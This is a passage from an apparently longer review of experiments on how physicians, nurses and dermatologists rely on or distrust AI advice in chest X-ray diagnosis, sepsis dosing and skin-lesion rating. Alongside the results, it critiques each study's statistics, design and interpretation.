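The second row has no direction because the paper does not state which label the model codes as 1, and the other coefficients do not make it clear. The coefficient for advice accuracy is negative in the model of ratings and positive in the model of diagnoses, although accurate advice raised both, so the coding must have changed between the two models.

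The statistical model allows the label's effect to differ between accurate and inaccurate advice, so with the usual coding its main label coefficient measures the effect for only one of them. That is probably accurate advice, because 127 physicians gave only 254 answers involving inaccurate advice, too few for a standard error as small as the published 0.18.

Over-reliance, however, means accepting inaccurate advice. For that advice, adding the model's interaction term gives an estimated label effect of 0.03 for radiologists and −0.20 for the other physicians, with standard errors of roughly 0.25. With that much uncertainty, radiologists could have accepted wrong advice up to about 13 percentage points more often under one label than under the other, and the other physicians up to about 16 points more often, which are differences large enough to matter to a hospital.

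The experiment was also better at detecting an effect on ratings than on diagnoses. A slight loss of confidence in the advice can lower a rating on a seven-point scale, but a diagnosis changes only when the physician goes from accepting the advice to rejecting it. Among radiologists, the label would have had to roughly double the odds of a correct diagnosis for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The AI label may have made them a little less willing to accept advice, in line with their ratings, but by too little for the experiment to detect.

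To demonstrate equal influence, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is negligible, perhaps 5 percentage points, and then collect enough answers for the whole confidence interval to fall within that limit. Later papers have treated the 2021 result as if it met this standard. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) cites it as evidence that people "still follow both sources of advice to the same degree". *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) took "no difference by source" from it as the starting hypothesis for a test of AI agents.

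Radiologists thought less of advice they believed came from an AI, but AI-labelled advice still strongly affected their diagnoses. "Distrust" may be too strong a word, since accurate AI-labelled advice averaged 4.96 out of 7 across both groups of physicians. The published models compare groups, so they don't show whether the radiologists who gave a piece of AI advice a low rating were the ones who accepted it. Gaube and colleagues have posted their data online, so someone could check this.

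### The follow-up with only correct advice

In the 2023 follow-up, Gaube and colleagues used the same materials and the same two labels with 106 radiologists and 117 internal or emergency physicians. This time all the advice was correct. In half the cases, arrows on the X-ray marked the area that supported the diagnosis. The analysis covers six of the eight cases because one X-ray was normal and had nothing to mark, and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

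According to the paper's abstract, physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, but the results don't support this. The AI label raised ratings by 0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.25. Radiologists rated AI-labelled advice 0.02 points higher, and the other physicians 0.04 points lower. Unlike the 2021 result for diagnoses, this null result is informative because the interval is narrow enough to rule out an average penalty of half a point for the AI label.

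The diagnoses did differ, however. The odds that a physician accepted the correct diagnosis were 2.10 times as high under the AI label (95% interval 1.22 to 3.59). That figure seems to apply to X-rays without arrows, and the model's interaction term reduces it to about 1.2 for X-rays with them. The AI label's advantage was not significant within any single specialty. The label affected what physicians did but had no detectable effect on how they rated the advice. This is the reverse of the 2021 pattern, though the evidence is not overwhelming.

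In the follow-up, radiologists did not again rate advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, and they were 0.32 points more confident in their diagnoses when it carried that label. These results are hard to reconcile with a settled distrust of AI among experts.

The obvious difference between the experiments is that some of the advice in 2021 was wrong. Gaube and colleagues suggest that people forgive a human's mistakes more readily than an AI's. To test this, they compared ratings of correct advice without arrows, which both experiments included. AI-labelled advice averaged 4.96 in the first experiment and 5.28 in the second, while the average for human-labelled advice hardly changed (5.28 and 5.26). Physicians who had seen the AI make mistakes apparently thought less of its correct advice too.

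This explanation is plausible but unproven. The second experiment took place two years after the first, with different physicians, so something other than the errors may have raised the ratings. And if physicians judged an AI's mistakes more harshly, its wrong advice should have lost more points than Dr. Johnson's, but in 2021 Dr. Johnson's lost slightly more, if anything. Physicians must have applied any penalty to the AI's advice in general rather than to the cases it got wrong. A proper test would randomly assign physicians to see errors or not, under each label, within one experiment.

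### Later experiments with labels

A direct replication of the 2021 experiment would need clinicians, some wrong advice and a decision that researchers can measure. Such replications are hard to find, and the closest studies each lack at least one of these elements.

In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023) showed 83 psychiatrists notes about a fictional patient with depression. More than half of the psychiatrists were residents. Each note came with a summary and a treatment recommendation, attributed to either an AI or the patient's own psychiatrist. On a five-point scale, the psychiatrists rated the summaries 3.07 under the AI label and 3.48 under the human one. They also rated correct recommendations lower under the AI label (3.13 against 3.61). Incorrect recommendations got low ratings under both labels (1.75 and 1.86).

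This result in another specialty supports the 2021 finding on ratings. But a psychiatrist who has treated the patient knows things that no summary contains, so participants had a reason, unrelated to algorithms, to prefer the human label. Maslej and colleagues did not ask participants to choose a treatment, so their experiment can't show whether the lower ratings went with lower reliance.

In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians rated psychological advice without knowing who had written it, then guessed whether it came from an AI or an expert. Their guesses were about as accurate as chance, and they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. The same prejudice could explain this, but because the clinicians chose the labels themselves, they may instead have credited advice to an expert because they already liked it.

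van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, did measure decisions, though with members of the public. In their first experiment, 46 people judged whether X-rays showed a fracture, with advice labelled as coming from an AI or from other participants. The label had no detectable effect on how often people agreed with the advice, but they took about 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI's. The delay persisted in a second experiment, where the human advisers were supposedly expert radiologists. The researchers attribute it to extra caution about algorithmic advice. In the first experiment, at least, that caution slowed people's decisions without detectably changing them.

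In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Accepting half of the wrong advice in a short online experiment therefore doesn't show that radiologists rely too much on AI in general.

CHEST-AI was not a real system, so the chest X-ray experiments measured how physicians respond to advice they believe comes from an algorithm, not how they respond to a deployed tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, makes the same point about a similar mammography experiment with invented AI suggestions. Physicians in both chest X-ray experiments had never used the system, and all they knew about it came from one flattering sentence. They also took part before today's much more capable models existed, and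 clinicians may now have quite different expectations of advice labelled "AI". Researchers have begun to test radiologists with text from real language models. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports one such experiment, but it varied the format of the explanations rather than the name of the adviser.

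## Intensive care experiments that compared attitudes with doses and gaze

The chest X-ray experiments compared groups of physicians, so they could not show whether the physicians with the lowest opinion of the AI's advice were the ones who resisted it. Researchers studying sepsis treatment have come closer to testing this by asking doctors for their opinions of AI and recording the doses the same doctors chose. In one experiment, they also tracked where the doctors looked.

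### A dose with no agreed right answer

Doctors give septic patients fluid and vasopressors so that enough blood reaches the organs, and too much or too little of either can be fatal. Excess fluid can injure organs, and according to *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, doctors may later have to remove it with diuretics.

Guidelines are clearest about initial treatment. According to Sivaraman and colleagues, they recommend about 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or roughly two litres for a 70-kilogram patient, and then a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low. After that, doctors have to judge how the patient is responding. Research shows that some strategies lower mortality on average, but a doctor can't know at the time which one is best for a particular patient.

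Doctors disagree a good deal as a result. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave US critical care physicians difficult cases with 14 to 16 possible treatments each. Without AI advice, the physicians between them chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case. Clinicians may also be more open to advice on these later decisions. Five clinicians interviewed for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* were sceptical of AI for the first round of fluid, where a protocol already exists, but more receptive for later fluids and the choice of vasopressor.

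When there is no right answer, researchers can still measure how much advice changes the dose clinicians choose, or invent advice so extreme that most specialists would call it unsafe.

### Attitudes and doses of 86 doctors

Nagendran and colleagues did the first of these in their 2023 experiment. Their 86 intensive care doctors had a median of 11 years' clinical experience. Each prescribed for 16 patients, four of them for practice. In the remaining 12 cases, the doctor saw one of four displays, three times each:

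- the patient's data alone (the baseline)
- the data plus a chart of the doses other doctors had given to similar patients
- the data plus the AI Clinician's suggested doses
- the data plus the AI's doses and an explanation.

The explanation listed the five features that made the patient most typical of the group the AI had assigned them to. This helped explain the grouping, but not why a particular dose was best for that group. Some doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible.

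No doctor prescribed for the same patient with and without the advice. The researchers instead compared different doctors' doses for the same patient:

| Added to the patient's data | Fluid: difference from baseline | Vasopressor: difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml/h (p = 0.872) | 0.04 mcg/kg/min (p = 0.201) |
| AI dose | 90 ml/h (p = 0.002) | 0.05 mcg/kg/min (p = 0.010) |
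| AI dose with explanation | 85 ml/h (p = 0.007) | 0.05 mcg/kg/min (p = 0.002) |

The AI's suggestions changed the doctors' prescriptions, and adding an explanation did not noticeably increase that influence. Yet when asked afterwards how likely they would be to use such a system, trainees averaged only 2.55 out of 5 and senior doctors 2.16, or about 2.4 overall. Both groups rated the usefulness of the explanations even lower, at 2.22 and 1.97 respectively.

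This is a mismatch between group averages. To see whether attitude mattered for individuals, Nagendran and colleagues combined each doctor's ratings of four statements about AI, given before the experiment, into an enthusiasm score. They then compared that score with how far each dose the doctor chose was from the AI's suggestion.

### What a correlation of −0.078 means

The correlation between enthusiasm and distance was −0.078 for fluid and −0.074 for vasopressor. More enthusiastic doctors tended to prescribe slightly closer to the AI's dose, as one would expect if attitude affected reliance, but attitude accounted for only about 0.6% of the variation in distance for fluid (0.078 squared is 0.006). If the fluid distances had a standard deviation of 200 ml/h (an invented figure), a doctor one standard deviation more enthusiastic than average would have prescribed only about 16 ml/h closer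 to the AI's dose.

Nagendran and colleagues conclude that attitude and AI-supported decisions were not correlated. The p-values, 0.075 and 0.092, are above the usual limit of 0.05. However, a correlation of −0.078 gives a p-value of 0.075 only with roughly 516 observations, which matches 86 doctors each seeing an AI dose in six cases. The calculation therefore seems to treat every prescription as separate evidence, although a doctor's six prescriptions all share one attitude score. If a doctor's prescriptions tend to resemble each other, the real uncertainty is larger than these p-values suggest.

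A single prescription is also a noisy measure of a doctor. The AI's suggestion was close to normal practice for some patients and far from it for others, so the distance depends heavily on the patient. Averaging each doctor's six distances would remove some of that noise and could reveal a stronger correlation. It would stay at −0.078 if each doctor's six distances were identical, and strengthen by a factor of √6, to about −0.19, if they were otherwise unrelated.

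With 86 doctors, a correlation of −0.19 would have a 95% interval of about −0.39 to 0.02. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a strong link between doctors' enthusiasm for AI and how closely their doses matched the AI's, but it can't rule out a modest one.

Closeness to the AI's dose also measures agreement rather than reliance, so a sceptic whose usual dose happens to match the AI's will appear to have followed it. Nagendran and colleagues posted their data online, so someone could check whether enthusiasts also prescribed closer to the AI's dose for patients where they weren't shown it.

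The published correlations use the enthusiasm doctors stated beforehand, not the likely-use rating of about 2.4 they gave at the end. The doctors as a group gave low ratings and changed their doses, but the paper doesn't establish that those who gave the lowest ratings were influenced as much as the rest. It also finds no correlation between doctors' ratings of the explanations and how close their doses were to the AI's when they had seen an explanation. Each doctor contributed only three such cases, so the noise is again considerable.

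### Why the dose shifts look larger than they are

The shifts of 70 to 90 ml/h are hard to interpret because the researchers counted every difference as positive. If doctors with the AI's advice gave 50 ml/h more than the baseline group for one patient and 50 ml/h less for another, the average shift would be 50 ml/h, not zero.

This makes sense if the AI recommended more fluid for the first patient and less for the second. But two groups of doctors will rarely choose exactly the same average dose, even when nobody advises either of them. Suppose that individual doctors' doses for a patient have a standard deviation of 150 ml/h, and that each group has 11 doctors (again, invented numbers). The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of

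150 × √(2/11) ≈ 64 ml/h

and its average size, ignoring the sign, is about 51 ml/h. With the signs kept, these chance differences would largely cancel over 24 patients. Without them, doctors appear to shift their doses by about 50 ml/h in response to nothing at all.

When doctors saw their colleagues' doses, their own fluid doses differed from baseline by 70 ml/h, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.872). Some of the 90 ml/h difference under AI advice must also be chance variation. Subtracting 70 from 90 wouldn't isolate the AI's effect, because seeing colleagues' doses may have raised prescriptions for some patients and lowered them for others.

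The significance tests are better evidence that the AI had an effect, though the researchers did not adjust them for multiple comparisons. A strict correction for the six tests in the table would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0083, and three of the four AI results would still be significant. The average movement towards the AI's dose, with movement away from it counted as negative, would show how large the effect was.

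Doctors also varied in how they responded. When a recommendation was higher than the baseline group's average, doses became more spread out, perhaps because only some doctors raised their dose to match. Doses became less spread out when the recommendation was lower. A shift in the average dose can therefore come with either more or less disagreement among doctors.

### Unsafe advice on a simulated ward

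The 2023 experiment presented patient data on a screen, which leaves out most of what happens at a bedside, and it didn't include clearly bad advice. The same research group addressed both limitations with an experiment in a simulated intensive care ward. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 physicians who took part. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyses the eye movements of 19 of them.

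Each physician saw six patients, played by a mannequin that they could examine. The room had a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse, who was one of the researchers. The physician chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw the AI's recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and then confirmed or changed the doses. Comparing the doses before and after the recommendation gives a direct measure of its influence, which the 2023 experiment lacked.

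The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves rather than using a real AI. For each physician, four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe. The first was always safe, so that physicians would begin with some trust in the tool. The unsafe ones were for extreme doses, such as a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves and high blood pressure. The researchers told the physicians that the tool had done well on past patients' data but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients.

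After each case, physicians said whether they would stop a machine from automatically carrying out the AI's recommendation. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152).

Physicians in this experiment caught most of the unsafe advice, which is evidence against the idea that doctors will do whatever a machine tells them. They did much better than the radiologists in the 2021 chest X-ray experiment, who accepted about half of the wrong advice. But the tasks differed, and a subtle error on an X-ray may be harder to notice than an extreme dose. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses could make the stopping rate look too high. Asking physicians whether they would stop a recommendation may also have prompted them to look for danger.

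The abstract gives a higher figure, that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe recommendations, compared with 29% for safe ones. These figures aren't comparable, because the 92% includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion without stopping the advice, while the 29% counts only those who stopped it. After seeing safe advice, physicians asked for a senior opinion in 36% of cases, so the comparable figure for safe advice is between 36% and 65%. Physicians had also asked for help in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation, which suggests that many requests had little to do with the AI.

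Even so, asking for a senior opinion is a safeguard. Physicians asked for one more often after unsafe advice, in 57% of cases, and they neither stopped the recommendation nor asked for help in only about 6 of the 76 unsafe cases. Junior physicians asked for an opinion in 70% of cases and senior physicians in 28%. Hospitals might therefore catch fewer errors when juniors have nobody to ask, such as at night.

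Physicians would have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. It is harder to judge whether this was under-reliance, because "safe" meant only that the dose was not extreme, and a physician may have had good reasons for preferring something else.

In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. The nurse persuaded 2 of the 38 physicians, both juniors, to let through an unsafe recommendation they had decided to stop.

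### Stopping the advice and moving towards it

Physicians judge the AI's dose when they answer the stop question, but their own prescriptions show what they would do for the patient. A physician can refuse to let the AI triple a vasopressor dose and still raise her own dose a little after seeing the suggestion.

Physicians changed at least one dose in 105 of the 228 cases, or 46%. The average changes were:

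| After seeing | Share who would stop the AI's dose | Change in fluid | Change in vasopressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe advice | 29% | 80 ml/h | 0.01 mcg/kg/min |
| Unsafe advice | 83% | 40 ml/h | 0.08 mcg/kg/min |

Physicians were far more likely to stop unsafe advice than safe advice, but their vasopressor doses changed eight times as much after they saw unsafe advice. This is probably mainly because the unsafe suggestions were much further from what they had planned. Festor and colleagues also calculated the weight of advice, which adjusts for that distance, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations.

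This result is strange if physicians could tell safe advice from unsafe advice as well as their stop decisions suggest, because we would expect them to give unsafe advice almost no weight. A few physicians may have accepted the unsafe advice and changed their doses a lot, while the rest ignored it.

A rough calculation makes this explanation doubtful. If all the movement came from the 13 or so cases in which the physician did not stop the unsafe advice, the vasopressor dose in those cases would have to change by an average of 76 × 0.08 / 13, or about 0.47. Among the 19 physicians in the eye-tracking analysis, the final dose differed from the unsafe suggestion by an average of 0.30. Adding back the average change of 0.08 suggests that the original gap was at most about 0.4, so a typical change of 0.47 would overshoot the AI's dose.

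Some physicians who would have stopped the unsafe advice therefore probably changed their own dose after seeing it. But this calculation combines averages from different sets of physicians, and the gap may have been unusually large in the 13 cases. Festor and colleagues observe that the physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which might have corrected the dose in a real hospital.

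As in the CORA experiment, there was no group that reconsidered without advice, so some of the 105 changes may have been second thoughts.

The experiment provides less evidence about stated trust. Its registration, which appears in Veeva's *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*, included a plan to analyse doctors with positive and negative attitudes to AI separately. The main text of the 2025 paper gives no results by attitude, though it reports that previous experience with AI made no difference to the primary outcomes.

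### Where the physicians looked

People can't always report accurately what influenced them, and a rating at the end of a session depends on memory. Eye tracking provides a check on self-reports because it records what people look at while they decide. The physicians on the simulated ward wore glasses with cameras pointed at their eyes and at the room. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes hold still on one spot.

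Physicians fixated on the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704 in safe cases (p = 0.002). They did not look at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin significantly more often, although one might expect them to if they were checking the patient's condition to work out why the AI had recommended the dose.

Physicians did not clearly look more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe either, averaging 94 fixations on them in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones. Nagendran and colleagues caution that they had too few physicians to detect a difference. If the two averages are treated as independent, the published confidence intervals imply a 95% interval of about −4 to 42 for the difference of 19 fixations. Physicians may therefore have paid no extra attention to explanations in unsafe cases, or more than 50% extra.

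The researchers showed the same explanations for safe and unsafe recommendations, so the explanations also couldn't have exposed the bad advice. The experiment didn't test whether an explanation that revealed a fault in the AI's reasoning would attract more attention or help physicians reject its dose.

At the end, the physicians rated the usefulness of the explanations 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. The doctors in the 2023 experiment gave a much lower rating, averaging about 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, but they had only a list of features. The later group had four kinds of explanation, including the predicted effect on mortality. Yet these physicians' ratings of each kind did not correlate with how often they looked at it.

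Nagendran and colleagues take this as further evidence that self-reports miss important parts of how people use AI, but the evidence is weak because only 19 physicians had usable eye-tracking data. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant. The 19 were also less experienced than the full group of 38, with 32% senior compared with 55%.

Useful explanations also won't necessarily attract more fixations. Physicians can take in a short chart at a glance, while a long passage of text requires many fixations even if it is worthless. The explanation based on examples from the AI's training data was one of the wordier ones, and physicians rated it lowest, at 1.4. A physician who looked at it often and called it useless may have been reporting accurately.

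Gaze does not measure influence, for similar reasons. A physician might stare at a dose because it is absurd, or glance at a plausible one and copy it. The number of fixations did not correlate clearly with how far physicians moved towards the AI's dose, for either safe or unsafe advice. Physicians also blinked about twice as often while looking at the AI screen and its explanations as while looking at the chart, monitor and mannequin (23.7 versus 12.0 times a minute). People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the many fixations on the AI screen may not have involved especially close attention.

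A larger experiment with chest X-rays also found that participants checked AI advice more when it was wrong. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 medical students and physicians to look for fluid around the lungs. Some could open a card showing which part of the image to check. When the AI was wrong, those with the card looked back and forth between its advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 times for the others. They rejected the wrong advice in 56.5% of cases, compared with 51.2% for the others. Han and colleagues do not treat this small improvement as evidence of better diagnosis, and they note that frequent switching can be a sign of uncertainty as well as of checking.

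### Thinking aloud with the AI Clinician

Listening to clinicians as they decide can provide some of what gaze leaves out. In their 2023 think-aloud study, Sivaraman and colleagues gave each of the 24 clinicians four patients to treat. They chose patients for whom the AI Clinician's advice differed from what most doctors had done, so that it would challenge the clinicians' own judgement. Each clinician treated the first patient without AI and the other three with its advice, and the researchers then sorted the clinicians into four types:

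| Type | Clinicians | Response to the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision from their own assessment |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took up some parts and rejected, adjusted or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Either adopted the advice or overruled it |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

The paper uses "Trust" as a label for behaviour and also calls this type "Rely". Both clinicians of this type were senior physicians. The types describe clinicians' behaviour only loosely, since the 12 negotiators made half of their 36 AI-assisted decisions without any apparent influence from the AI.

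As clinicians moved from patient to patient, they saw the AI's advice first as a plain recommendation, then with a chart of the features behind it, and finally with a ranking of alternative treatments. On a seven-point scale, they rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the feature chart than with the plain recommendation. They also reported that the AI had a more positive effect on their confidence with the chart. Yet they chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with every display, compared with 33% when they had not seen its advice.

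This looks like a gap between rated usefulness and behaviour, but each display accounts for only 24 decisions, so 33% is 8 decisions and 42% is 10. The study could easily have missed a difference of 25 percentage points between two displays. Every clinician also saw the displays in the same order, so they may have rated the feature chart higher partly because they were getting used to the tool.

Comparing people instead of displays does show a match between opinion and behaviour. The negotiators rated the AI's usefulness at 4.6 on average, and the other clinicians rated it at 2.8. Most of those others were in the Ignore group, so clinicians who used some of the advice generally thought better of it than those who used none. This doesn't show whether the opinion or the behaviour came first, because clinicians rated the advice after each decision and may have called it useful because they had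 just used some of it.

The rate of full agreement also doesn't capture some of the AI's possible effects. Without AI, clinicians made the same choice as most of the senior physicians 63% of the time. With AI this fell to 50%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Only 6 of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that differed from the senior physicians' choice fully matched the AI's recommendation. If the drop was real, some clinicians moved away from the usual treatment because of the AI's advice without fully adopting it. Thinking aloud may also have changed their decisions, since people can approach a task differently when they have to explain themselves.

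In 2026, Sivaraman and colleagues tested this kind of partial influence in an experiment with 228 physicians. Five sepsis experts scored every available treatment in advance, so the reference standard reflected expert opinion rather than patient outcomes. The researchers chose complex cases, in which the AI's advice was often poor.

Showing physicians a single recommended treatment increased how often they chose it from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. But physicians who saw poor advice also seemed to choose treatments one step away from it more often (38.8% compared with 25.5%, p = 0.09), and these were much more likely to be good choices than treatments further away.

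Overall, physicians given a recommendation chose one of the best treatments 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Always following the AI would have resulted in one of the best treatments only 31.8% of the time. A few physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient. One explained, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision."

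## Studies that pair trust ratings with decisions case by case

The 2023 sepsis experiment used a single attitude score per doctor for a whole series of doses. In their vignette experiment, Choudhury and colleagues collected a trust rating and a decision for each piece of advice, 1,428 pairs in all.

### Nurses and physicians who accepted half of the wrong advice

The participants, 59 nurses and 9 physicians, judged advice that a language model had written about adults with common complaints. Each of the two sets of 21 cases contained 10 correct recommendations and 11 errors that the researchers had inserted on purpose. After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct. They gained ten points for accepting correct advice or rejecting wrong advice and lost ten otherwise, so anyone who accepted everything would have finished below zero.

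The first four recommendations were always right. In one set, average trust reached 5.38 out of 7 by the fourth case, then dropped to 3.56 on the fifth, the first with a wrong recommendation. Participants gave this rating before learning that the advice was wrong, so many had probably noticed a problem. Across both sets, 28 of the 68 participants still accepted the first wrong recommendation. Over the whole experiment, the 68 participants accepted 374 of 748.

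Clinicians' decisions separated right advice from wrong at least as sharply as their trust ratings did, so these results don't show that clinicians were better at spotting errors when rating advice than when deciding whether to accept it. For wrong advice, trust fell by 0.42 of the standard deviation of the ratings, and acceptance fell by about 0.71 of the standard deviation of the accept-or-reject decisions. The comparison is rough because the model behind the trust figure adjusts for case difficulty and other factors, while the acceptance figures are raw.

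The published totals also limit how far participants' decisions can have departed from their trust ratings. Participants gave a trust score of 2 or lower about 253 times and didn't accept 486 recommendations, so possibly nobody ever accepted advice they had rated that low. They gave scores of 6 or higher about 386 times but accepted 942 recommendations, so at least 556 acceptances went with a score below 6, which means participants often accepted advice without trusting it strongly. Whether they often accepted advice they distrusted is still unknown, and Choudhury and colleagues say they did not test the link between a participant's trust and the same participant's decision.

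If anything, the design probably made ratings and decisions look more alike than they were. The trust score included participants' predictions of their own behaviour, and they gave their ratings on the same screen as their decisions. They decided first, so a participant who had just clicked "accept" had a reason to rate the advice in a way that justified that choice.

Other features make the 50% hard to interpret. In one of the two sets, participants had 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted 50 missing decisions as rejections, reasoning that anyone who trusted the advice enough to act on it would have accepted it in time. Leaving those decisions out raises over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) only to 51.7%, but lowers under-reliance (rejecting right advice) from 16.5% to 13.2%.

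The participants came from a paid online survey panel, and nobody checked that they were nurses or physicians. Nurses don't normally make primary care diagnoses on their own, so those in the study may have had little basis for rejecting a plausible one. GPT-4 drafted the cases using a 2010 textbook, and one physician reviewed them. Everyone who worked through a given set saw the errors on the same cases, so some of the difference in how participants responded to right and wrong advice may come from the cases themselves.

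The experiment also tested whether general attitudes predict trust in specific advice. Before the first case, participants answered the same three trust questions about AI recommendations in general. Their answers had no clear link with their later trust in individual recommendations, which rose by only 0.07 points for each extra point of general trust (95% interval −0.11 to 0.26). Intention to use AI predicted this later trust better, with a rise of 0.39 points for each point on its five-point scale. The model included both measures, and people who trust AI usually want to use it too, so the estimate for intention may include some of the effect of general trust. Still, a hospital that measured only general trust might learn little about how its staff would judge a given recommendation.

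### Dermatologists who mostly kept their own answer

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, recorded clinicians' answers before showing them the AI's advice, which Choudhury and colleagues did not do. Their 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15 years' experience, looked at images of 24 skin lesions and rated each on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). They then saw a simulated AI's rating of the lesion and could change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong in 5 of the 24 cases.

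The dermatologists changed their answers little after seeing the AI's advice, with an average weight of advice of about 0.1. Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, though copying the AI every time would have given them 79%. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in 10% of cases (RAIR, 139 of 1,384). They kept their own correct answer against wrong advice in 86% of cases (RSR, 487 of 569). The physicians who used CORA, also in dermatology, accepted 64% of the corrections they needed.

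Some of the low RAIR comes from the scoring. A slider position counted as correct only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or from 1 to 40 for a benign one. A dermatologist who first rated a melanoma at 20, saw the AI's rating of 80 and moved halfway, to 50, would count as not having relied on the AI at all. The weight of advice captures such partial moves, but it was also low.

Küper and colleagues conclude that dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, based on an average weight of advice that was slightly higher when the AI was right. That average includes many cases in which the dermatologist and the AI already agreed on the diagnosis. When they disagreed, dermatologists gave up 10% of their wrong answers after correct advice and 14% of their right answers after incorrect advice. By this measure, they did not distinguish good advice from bad, and they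 avoided most of the AI's errors by ignoring most of its advice.

Stated trust did predict reliance. After the 24 cases, the dermatologists rated five statements about the system, such as "I believe in the system", from 1 to 5. Each extra point of trust was associated with a RAIR about 5 percentage points higher, meaning that dermatologists accepted more of the corrections they needed, and an RSR about 7 points lower, meaning that they also gave up more of their right answers.

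The paper reports that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in RAIR and 21% in RSR. These figures can't be right, because the test statistics printed next to them imply about 6% and 4%. The larger numbers are probably the correlations, 0.24 and 0.21, written as percentages. The 5.8% reported for weight of advice does fit its test statistic.

A correlation of 0.24 among 223 people has a 95% interval of about 0.11 to 0.36, so the link is real but modest. The result for the 86 intensive care doctors did not rule out a link of this size.

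The true link may be stronger than 0.24, because each dermatologist's RAIR is based on only about six cases on average. The direction of influence is less certain, because the dermatologists rated the system after using it. A dermatologist who had moved her slider towards the AI's position several times might have rated the system higher to be consistent.

### Trust measured before the next decision

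Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, avoided this problem by asking for a trust rating after every case and comparing it with the participant's decision on the next case. In their experiments, members of the public answered school science questions, and medical doctors recruited through Prolific, an online research panel, made diagnoses.

Each doctor diagnosed 30 invented patients, reading a list of symptoms and choosing one of four diagnoses for each. The doctor then saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and its confidence, made a final choice, learned the right answer and rated trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right 71% of the time, and the doctors were right 74% of the time without it. Srinivasan and Thomason discarded data from participants whose unaided accuracy was close to guessing, in case they had lied about being doctors.

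When doctors and the AI disagreed, their trust after the previous case predicted what they did:

| | Trust high | Trust lower |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong diagnosis | 26% | 8% |

| | Trust low | Trust higher |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's right diagnosis | 68% | 40% |

As with the dermatologists, doctors who trusted the AI more followed more of its advice, whether it was right or wrong, so trust predicted both over-reliance and under-reliance.

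The correlations in the paper look far stronger than those from the dermatologists. Across the doctors' experiment and two with the public, trust had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 with how often people switched to the AI's answer. Srinivasan and Thomason calculated these correlations by pooling everyone's decisions and comparing the switch rate at each trust rating, of which there were at most 11. Averaging within each rating strengthens the correlation because it removes most of the variation between cases and between people. If the doctors had faced equally many AI errors at high and lower trust, a rise in acceptance from 8% to 26% would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.24 across individual decisions, which is about the size of the link that Küper and colleagues found.

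The evidence on doctors is also limited. The first experiment included 20 doctors, who would have disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis in only about 150 cases. Pooling the decisions mixes two patterns. Some doctors may trust the AI and follow it throughout, or the same doctor may follow it more after her trust has risen. Only the second pattern would show that a change in trust goes with a change in behaviour.

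In later experiments, some of them with doctors, Srinivasan and Thomason used the trust rating to decide what the AI should display. The AI added an explanation supporting its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Across doctors and the public, under-reliance fell by 13 to 31% in the low-trust moments, and over-reliance fell by 10 to 23% in the high-trust moments. The ratings were therefore informative enough to help time an explanation. The experiments with forced pauses and with a real language model did not include doctors.

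Asking people to rate their trust after every case could change how they use the advice. Srinivasan and Thomason checked this with members of the public, who switched to the AI's answer in 48.6% of disagreements when they had to give ratings and in 49.9% when they did not. The similar rates offer some reassurance about the method, though clinicians might react differently.

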